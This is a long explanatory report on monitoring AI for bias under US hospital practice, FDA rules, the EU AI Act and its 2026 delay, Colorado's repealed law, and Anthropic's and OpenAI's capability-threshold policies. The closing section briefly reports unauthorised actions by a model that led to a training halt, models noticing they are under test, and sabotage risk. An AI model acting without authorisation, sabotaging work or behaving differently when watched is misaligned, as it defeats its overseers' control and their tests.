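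Hospitals with fewer resources checked fewer of their models for bias. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 31% of independent hospitals had checked all or most models, compared with 62% of those in larger hospital systems. Small hospitals also have fewer patients in each group, so they may be unable to detect a serious gap on their own, even if they check carefully. Hospitals that use the same model could pool their counts, but they would also need to compare results hospital by hospital, because pooling can hide gaps, as it did in the hiring data.

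By contrast, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, describes the tracking of fairness by subgroup as uncommon and poorly standardised. One readmission model in the review was trained on data in which more than 75% of patients were white, and its developers had not compared its performance across groups. The review and the survey can both be right, because respondents could answer yes to the survey if they had checked only a few models once.

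A newer survey reports on AI use but not on bias checks. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. Sensitivity is of little help in judging such notes, so a hospital would need to count something else, such as errors in notes for patients who speak English as a second language.

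### What the Food and Drug Administration requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its developer intends to diagnose or treat disease. Normally the developer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so a model that improves with retraining may need clearance repeatedly. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The developer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

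In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the developer will build, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Such plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a plan gives regulators a version of what Ajarra and Basu ask for, a set of updates examined in advance.

US rules for the period after sale rely mainly on reports of individual harm. Developers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA can also order further studies of some devices. Reports of single cases are a poor way to find bias, because each missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary error until somebody counts hundreds of them by group. The FDA has set no general limit on the gap in performance between groups and has no general rule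 requiring hospitals to monitor bias. EU law, by contrast, requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

Much hospital software falls outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative software, such as billing and scheduling tools. It also excludes some programs that advise doctors, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice.

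Voluntary projects may provide some of the missing monitoring. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November that ECRI, a nonprofit, was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices after deployment. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

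In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) also calls on buyers to act as federal requirements narrow. The article assigns specific decisions to specific hospital leaders and provides sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. It proposes a tiered version for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Contract terms matter most to these hospitals because they are the least able to build a monitor themselves and need the developer to supply version histories and results by group.

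## The European Union's rights assessments and monitoring after sale

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. An American hospital that wants its supplier to keep checking a model for bias has to write that into the contract. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the stage that covers high-risk systems, so no developer or deployer has had to carry out the Act's duties for these systems yet, and there is no record of results.

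*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's current text. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which includes choosing whom to hire, deciding who gets public benefits, scoring borrowers and examining visa applications. It can also be high-risk as part of a product, such as a medical device, that must undergo an outside safety assessment.

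A developer may decide that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Developers who use this exemption must register the system in a public database, whereas there is no public record when New York employers decide that their hiring software is exempt. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that the July amendments removed the developer's reasons and the countries of sale from the public entry. Outsiders will still see that a developer claimed the exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim was right.

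### How the Act divides the work

Suppose a software company sells a credit scoring system to a bank, which uses it to decide who gets a personal loan. Credit scoring is on the list, although software that only detects financial fraud is not. The system profiles applicants, so the company can't claim the exemption.

Under Article 9, the company must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are (including when customers misuse the system), add any risks discovered after sale, and address them. One foreseeable risk is that recent migrants get low scores because they have short credit histories. The company must test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds it set in advance. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for bias and correct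 what it finds.

The Act doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap between groups is too large. It requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Among the listed uses, the Act provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems, so a company selling a credit-scoring system makes that judgement itself. Article 9 also covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving its customers information. The Act mostly leaves it to the bank to assess how a refused loan affects a family in a particular town.

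After the sale, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. But the bank holds the records of who received a loan and who repaid it. Under the Act, deployers may supply such data and must inform the developer "where relevant", but the Act doesn't specify what they have to send. The company would be wise to specify this in the sales contract.

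Under Article 26, the bank must follow the instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. The bank must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights, stop using it and inform the company and the authorities.

The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The Act doesn't require those rules to include a comparison of loan decisions between groups, so a bank could meet its duty without monitoring for bias if its financial supervisor doesn't ask for it.

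A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, and discriminatory lending could be such a breach. The company must report a serious incident within 15 days of when it or the bank becomes aware of it, but this period never starts if nobody measures the gap between groups.

### When a change starts new duties

The company can describe planned changes in its original assessment, much as American developers of medical software can in a predetermined change control plan. A change it did not plan counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. If the bank makes such a change, for instance by retraining the system in a way the company did not foresee, the bank takes on the developer's duties.

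The law also treats a bank as the developer if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to score borrowers, because this turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is. The company that built the chatbot must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The new use triggers these duties regardless of the chatbot's measured ability. Some of the EU's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models do depend on capability.

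### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must do so for all the listed uses except safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. Other private companies must do so only for credit scoring and for pricing or risk assessment in life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that screens applicants with software like that of pymetrics would therefore not need a rights assessment, even though hiring software is high-risk.

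The assessment has six required parts. The right-hand column shows what the bank might write.

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Scoring online applications for personal loans |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every day for three years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, especially recent migrants and people who have just divorced |
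| The specific risks of harm to them | A wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere at a much higher rate |
| Human oversight | A trained loan officer can overrule any score |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A second officer reviews each complaint, and a named manager can suspend the system |

The bank may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, or one the developer has already made. It must update the assessment when it considers any of the six parts out of date. Updates have no fixed schedule, unlike New York City's yearly audit, so a bank that doesn't look for changes may never find a reason to update.

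The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. The assessment therefore goes to a body with legal powers, which Metcalf and colleagues found missing in the Myanmar case. But the article doesn't require the supervisor to approve the assessment or even reply to it. It also doesn't require the bank to publish the assessment or consult applicants while writing it.

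The penalty a bank would face for skipping the assessment is unclear. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of certain listed articles. The list includes Article 26 but not Article 27, which requires the assessment. Member states must set penalties for any breach of the Act, so the penalty for skipping the assessment may vary from country to country.

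### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments came in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
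| Commission template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

The delay formally covers the chapter that contains Articles 9, 26 and 27. Article 72, on monitoring after sale, is in a different chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also delayed, so Article 72 probably has nothing to apply to until they take effect.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. The exemption covers every copy of the same model. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can still sell the unchanged product in 2029 without meeting the new requirements, and the bank that buys it would apparently need no rights assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their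 design doesn't change.

This rule could discourage improvements. A company that discovers bias in an old system might have to redesign it, and a significant redesign would bring the system under the whole Act. The company could avoid this by leaving the system as it is, although laws against discrimination would still apply.

The rights assessment used to "complement" the data protection impact assessment that many deployers already have to write. Under the amendments, a deployer may now refer to sections of the data protection assessment, or copy them into the rights assessment, if those sections already meet a requirement of Article 27.

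That saves the bank from describing the same database twice. EDRi accepts this use but fears that deployers will point to the older document and skip the rest. In its experience, most organisations focus on data security when they assess data protection, and some harms have little to do with personal data. For example, a bank's data protection assessment may cover in detail who can open an applicant's file but not what happens to people who are refused a loan. A supervisor could detect this shortcut by checking whether the copied sections name specific groups and harms.

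### Why measuring bias requires sensitive data

An auditor can't compare two groups without knowing who belongs to each. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 applications, 2,000 of them from members of an ethnic minority, and approves 6,000. Its records don't include ethnicity. The table shows two of the many ways the approvals could be divided between the groups.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
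| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved, if rates are equal | 4,800 (60%) | 1,200 (60%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Approved, if rates are unequal | 5,200 (65%) | 800 (40%) | 6,000 (60%) |

In the second case the impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.65, or 0.62, but the bank sees the same total in both.

The bank could try to get round this by comparing districts. Suppose 2,500 applications come from a district where half the applicants belong to the minority, and 7,500 from one where a tenth do. If approval depends only on ethnicity, as in the unequal case, the bank approves 52.5% of applications from the first district and 62.5% from the second. The ratio is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold of the American four-fifths rule, so a bank using that rule would find no problem. The comparison hides most of the gap because each district contains both groups.

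EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other characteristics. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so an agency such as Amsterdam's can test for bias by nationality more easily than by ethnicity. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems, but not deployers, use the protected information to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias also arises outside high-risk systems. This part of the Omnibus was not delayed, so the bank can already use it.

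To use these records, the bank must show that it could not detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the records with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), limit who can see them and write down why it needs them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

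The bank also may not give other parties access to the records. This makes it harder to divide the work between the bank, which knows the applicants, and the software company, which understands the model. The company could send code for the bank to run on its own records, and the bank could return only totals for each group, as Amsterdam did for the reporters who examined Smart Check. Totals would also help the bank meet its duty to delete the records. A cumulative sum like the one in the hospital example needs only each week's gap, so the bank could keep monitoring without storing anybody's ethnicity for years.

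Even if the bank is allowed to use data on ethnicity, it would have to ask applicants for it, and many might refuse, as they do in New York. Article 4a also doesn't require the bank to look for bias. With complete data, the bank still couldn't count the refused applicants who would have repaid, just as the benefits office can't count the wrong claims it never investigates.

EDRi opposes the wider permission. It argues that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data, and that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of building AI. It worries most about systems outside the high-risk category, which regulators examine less closely. These objections are serious because a leaked list of borrowers' religions could do lasting damage. But a ban would also protect a lender whose system discriminates, because nobody could prove the discrimination from its records. As a reasonable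 compromise, the lender could ask a sample of applicants for such data and have a statistician who takes no part in lending hold the answers.

### The case for and against the delay

The European Parliament and Council say the duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards that tell developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Applying the duties on the original date would have made compliance much more expensive than expected.

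The missing standards are a problem because the Act's wording is so general. One credit scoring company might test for equal approval rates and another for equal default rates, and each could call its remaining risk acceptable. Amsterdam's experience shows how much the choice of test matters. A company might also pay for a large testing programme and then have to redo it when a standard requires different tests.

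EDRi replies that people will be exposed for longer to systems without the full safeguards, in areas such as welfare, policing and work. It also thinks the delay rewards developers who put their products on the market before the deadline. In its view, the EU should have dealt with the late preparations by issuing guidance and funding the authorities. Colorado's legislature went further than the EU and repealed the state's impact assessment law before it took effect.

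The Omnibus gives no figure for the money the delay saves, and EDRi doesn't estimate how many people a biased system will harm in the extra 16 months. The lack of standards is a much stronger reason to delay some duties than others. A developer needs to know how to test for bias, but a bank doesn't need a technical standard to describe whom its system affects, what they could lose and who handles complaints. Legislators could have kept the original date for the rights assessment and postponed only the technical requirements, provided that each country had an authority ready to receive the results.

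### Trials of rights assessments and the missing templates

The best-known trials of a similar assessment took place in the Netherlands. In 2021 researchers at Utrecht University designed the IAMA, a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, for the Dutch interior ministry. A team with varied expertise discusses why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and model it will use, and how staff will act on the output. The team then works out which rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether the aim justifies the effect on those rights. Article 27's six parts do not include that last question, which is close to the one Amsterdam's Participation Council kept asking about Smart Check.

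Fifteen Dutch public bodies later tried the IAMA on their own algorithms. These trials can show whether officials are able to complete the assessment and find the discussion useful. Because the trials had no comparison group and did not follow the people affected, they can't show whether anyone was treated better as a result.

Amsterdam completed a human rights assessment of Smart Check and still went ahead with a live pilot, which it stopped only after measuring the model's errors. One case can't show that rights assessments fail, and this assessment may have improved the design in unrecorded ways. But the case suggests that a supervisor who receives a well-written assessment should also ask for error rates by group.

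Deployers will probably rely heavily on the official questionnaire template for the rights assessment. If it has no questions about children or rural customers, deployers may leave those groups out of their assessments, as Johnson and Heidari's classroom experiment suggests. The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, to develop the template but sets no deadline. In June 2026, EDRi still described this as a future task. Scholars have already begun work on templates. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), for example, sets out the main elements of a possible one.

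Other guidance is also late. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as a new draft in July. For monitoring after sale, the original Act provided for a binding template, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. If the Commission publishes the guidance and template on the last permitted day, the software company will have three months to adapt its monitoring plan before its duties begin.

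## Colorado's impact assessment law, repealed before it took effect

Colorado's legislators repealed their impact assessment requirement, while the European Union only postponed its rights assessments. Colorado's 2024 law would have made companies assess their hiring, lending and housing software for discrimination every year. In May 2026 legislators replaced it with a law that gives people rights after a decision goes against them but doesn't require anyone to assess the software as a whole.

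### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

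An employer that screened applicants with such software would also have needed a risk management programme, with procedures and staff for finding and reducing these risks. It would have had to complete an impact assessment when it deployed the system, at least once a year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, including one made by the vendor. Employers in New York do not have to reassess early after such a change.

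In each assessment, the employer would have had to describe the system's purpose, its data and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to address that risk. The employer would also have had to list the metrics used to evaluate the system and explain how it was monitored after launch. The act named no fairness measure and set no maximum gap between groups, which would have left employers about as much freedom as Canadian departments have.

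The employer would also have had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination. If the employer found any, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general, who could also demand to see the assessments. The public would have seen only a general statement on the employer's website.

An employer that met these requirements would have had a rebuttable presumption in its favour. If the attorney general sued, the court would have assumed that the employer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general's evidence showed otherwise. A company that found and fixed its own violation would also have had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework.

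These benefits would have given company lawyers a reason to want the kind of records Selbst expected them to avoid. But the presumption depended mainly on following procedures, so an employer that kept careful paperwork might still have received it despite a large gap in outcomes between groups.

### How the act lost its supporters

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts what followed. Within a month Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the act. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and four other leading Democrats asked for a delay until January 2027. That August the legislature moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing the duties.

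Polis then convened a working group, which delivered a draft replacement in March 2026, according to StateScoop. On 9 April, before legislators had introduced a bill based on the draft, xAI sued. The company, which develops the general-purpose language model Grok, said the act would cover it because people use Grok to screen résumés and process mortgage documents.

xAI based much of its case on an exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which allowed companies to treat groups differently to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. It argued that, with this exception, the act would force it to make Grok express the state's views, violating its right to free speech. It also called the act's central terms unconstitutionally vague and objected that Colorado was regulating work done in other states.

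The federal government joined the case about two weeks later. An executive order issued by President Trump in December 2025 had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the intervention as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under that order. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

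On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement to suspend enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later, with Rodriguez again as a sponsor, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, but the working group had proposed substantial changes before xAI sued, and the act's backers had wanted to revise it for almost two years.

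The repeal does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the 2024 duties seem to have formally applied from 30 June 2026. Only the attorney general, Weiser, could have enforced them, and he had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

This history shows that an assessment law can be politically fragile even while the party that passed it is still in power. It provides no evidence on whether the assessments would have worked, because the state never enforced the requirement to write them and nobody could compare results with and without them.

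### What the new law keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision in most of the same areas. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
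| Risk management programme | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At deployment, yearly and after substantial changes | None |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons and the AI's role | Plain description of the decision and the technology's role, within 30 days |
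| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Records | Assessments, for three years after final use | Proof of compliance, for three years after each decision |

The 2024 act already contained the individual rights in the lower half of the table, so the new law mainly removes the duties in the upper half. It also makes human review more demanding. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply defer to the software.

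Developers must tell deployers about the software's known limitations and any material update. An update no longer triggers a new assessment, but developers and deployers must both keep records that may help an investigator work out which version made a decision.

Existing discrimination law still applies. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, the new act divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. A developer therefore has some reason to test for bias even though the act doesn't require it.

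### The case against the 2024 duties

Critics had good reason to call the 2024 duties vague. An employer could not have known how much care was reasonable, how large a gap was acceptable or, as in Amsterdam, which measure to use. An employer that guessed wrong risked a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, or up to $2 million if the state had counted each of 100 rejected applicants as a violation. Courts routinely apply the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, but they rely on generations of earlier decisions, and Colorado's employers would have had none.

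The work would also have burdened small firms most. Describing a system and its risks takes much the same time whether an employer hires ten people a year or a thousand, and a small buyer has little power to get answers from a vendor. The 2024 act partly addressed this by exempting employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from assessments and risk management programmes if they used the software as intended and didn't train it on their own data. They would still have owed applicants reasonable care and explanations. Small developers had no similar exemption, so a start-up with ten employees would have faced the same duties as a large vendor.

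Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the new law has no exemption for small organisations. The smallest employers therefore gained less from the repeal than the debate suggested, because the old act had already excused many of them from the most expensive work.

Businesses don't necessarily welcome clearer rules either. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to the attorney general's October draft. One rule would require deployers to name every source of the personal data used in a decision, including data brokers and former employers. Crenshaw argues that such a precise requirement is unworkable for companies with many suppliers, and wants them to disclose only categories of sources. He also complains that the state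 has published no estimate of what the rules will cost, so the dispute over cost still lacks good figures.

### One rejected applicant

The best argument for the 2024 act is that discrimination often shows up only in the results for a whole group, which no single applicant can see. Suppose a woman in Denver applies for an accounting job, the employer's software gives her a low score, and the employer rejects her without an interview.

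In one version of the story, the software has wrongly recorded that she left her last job in 2021 instead of 2025. Under the new law, she learns within 30 days that software influenced the decision and how to ask for her data. After she corrects the date, a trained reviewer reads her file and invites her to an interview. A yearly assessment would probably have missed this mistake because it affected only one person. Critics of the 2024 act can fairly say that her right to a correction helped her more than an assessment would have.

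In the other version, all her data is correct, but she spent three years caring for her children and the software marks down anyone with a long career break. She can't correct the score because it is a prediction, and the reviewer may think someone who has worked as an accountant more recently is the safer choice. But across all 1,000 applicants, the software selected 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The table shows what happens if a tenth of the rejected applicants ask for a review and the reviewer reverses a quarter of those decisions.

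| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Selected by the software | 80 (20%) | 240 (40%) |
| Rejected applicants who ask for a review | 32 | 36 |
| Rejections reversed | 8 | 9 |
| Selected after review | 88 (22%) | 249 (41.5%) |

Human review raises the impact ratio only from 0.50 to 0.53. Even if every rejected applicant asked for a review, and the reviewer again reversed a quarter of the rejections, the ratio would reach only 0.73. A reviewer might notice that many of the files involve career breaks, but the new law doesn't require anyone to count those files.

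The applicant could sue under discrimination law, and the court could order the employer to hand over the results for all 1,000 people. But she would first need a reason to suspect a pattern and probably a lawyer willing to take the case, and her own file would be little help in getting either.

The 2024 act would have made the employer more likely to find the gap, but the employer might still have missed it. To find it, the employer would have needed to know applicants' sex and choose a measure that revealed the difference. If its lawyers had concluded that the job justified the penalty for career breaks, the employer could have called the gap lawful and reported nothing. The applicant could not have demanded the assessment or sued under the act, so she would have depended on the employer to change the software or on the attorney general to intervene.

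The two versions need different remedies, and the 2024 act at least provided for both. A narrower replacement could have kept the individual rights and required larger employers to count outcomes by group each year, using a measure set by the state. That would have addressed much of the complaint about vagueness, but not all of the complaint about cost.

### Where the law stood in December 2026

The new duties were still due to begin on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general has to adopt rules on explanations and individual rights by then. His October draft includes a presumption that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the decision matched it. An employer could rebut this by showing, for example, that a person had independently reviewed substantial information.

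This would make it harder for employers to exempt themselves than it is in New York. Crenshaw objects that the presumption would also apply to a careful reviewer who happens to agree with the software. That is a fair criticism, although the reviewer's notes should often be enough to rebut the presumption.

The lawsuit was also unresolved. In April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction (*Minute Order*, 2026). The court also barred the attorney general from acting on violations of either law that occur up to 14 days after it decides that request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended, and no ruling appears to have followed.

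If the state adopted its rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to file. If the court then ruled on 12 March, the attorney general could act only on violations after 26 March. Even if xAI lost, the state could not enforce the new law against an employer that ignored it in January, unless the court changed its order.

xAI will probably have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the new act drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination that the company attacked. The act also excludes chatbots that nobody markets or configures for the decisions it covers, provided that their terms of use forbid that use. Grok might therefore fall outside the law if xAI adopted such terms and stopped promoting it for screening applicants.

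If enforcement begins, it will start with few resources. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the state has brought and how many companies missed the 60-day deadline. The report doesn't have to include selection rates or any other measure of how the software treated different groups.

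## Safeguards tied to model capability at Anthropic and OpenAI

Colorado's 2026 act excludes many general-purpose chatbots, but Anthropic and OpenAI have written their own rules for the models behind their chatbots. Each company identifies capabilities that could lead to disaster, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds, regardless of who will use the models.

### What the thresholds cover

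Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has four thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each, High and Critical, which the company describes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to it, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The table gives Anthropic's plans. It also gives OpenAI's responses to High capability, as summarised in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

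| Company | Dangerous ability | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, repeated attempts to defeat the filters, and security for the model's files |
| Anthropic | Replacing the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | At least the same protections, covering more uses |
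| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and give wide access | Public reports on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic | Automating research, above all AI research | Stronger security, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
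| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | The same, and probably safeguards against the model itself when OpenAI uses it widely in-house |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Security controls |

### One threshold from definition to decision

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them.

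Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, progress is normally ninefold a year, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. At double speed, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

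The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, and AI tools brought it back to that rate, AI would have doubled the speed of research without meeting the threshold.

No single test can show whether a company has reached such a point. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

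*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the November decision through the company's filings for its stock market listing. In an earlier version, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

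Meeting the threshold triggers the safeguards in the table but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It also promises a delay if every competitor with an equally capable model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker.

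The first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the policy now contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He is largely right about the decision to stop, but Anthropic still commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to commissioning a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy.

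The risk report is the closest thing in Anthropic's policy to an impact assessment. Staff describe each danger, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report, so Anthropic approves its own assessment, much as a Canadian department does. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A decision based on future models may therefore not require that review yet.

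The tests are also becoming less dependable because models often consider that they may be under test, as the UK AI Security Institute has found. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limit of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Why neither framework has a threshold for bias

Neither company has a threshold for bias or discrimination. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which restricts what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts.

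According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Discrimination in hiring is plausible, and auditors can measure it, if imperfectly. But it is hardly novel, and it usually builds up over thousands of separate decisions, so it would probably fail at least one criterion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 and now addresses it through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and through limits on using its tools for political campaigning.

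Both companies also test their models for bias, but these frameworks don't require them to add a safeguard or hold a model back based on the results. Keeping a plan for disasters short makes sense, but it means the gap in how a model treats different groups could double from one version to the next without crossing any threshold.

### The halts of 2026

Both companies held back models during 2026.

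| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run indefinitely | A security incident, and a model that might have Critical cyber capability |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Some training | Unauthorised actions by its model Claude |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety and alignment tests |
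| 30 November | Anthropic | Training of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new advanced models | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Only the August halt was openly linked to a capability threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that it decided on 7 August that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for that level and required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified them. In August, OpenAI continued some training and testing in more isolated computing environments and paused much other work on the model until it had the same protection. This was less than a full halt, though OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" be Critical. OpenAI also announced that it would revise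 the framework.

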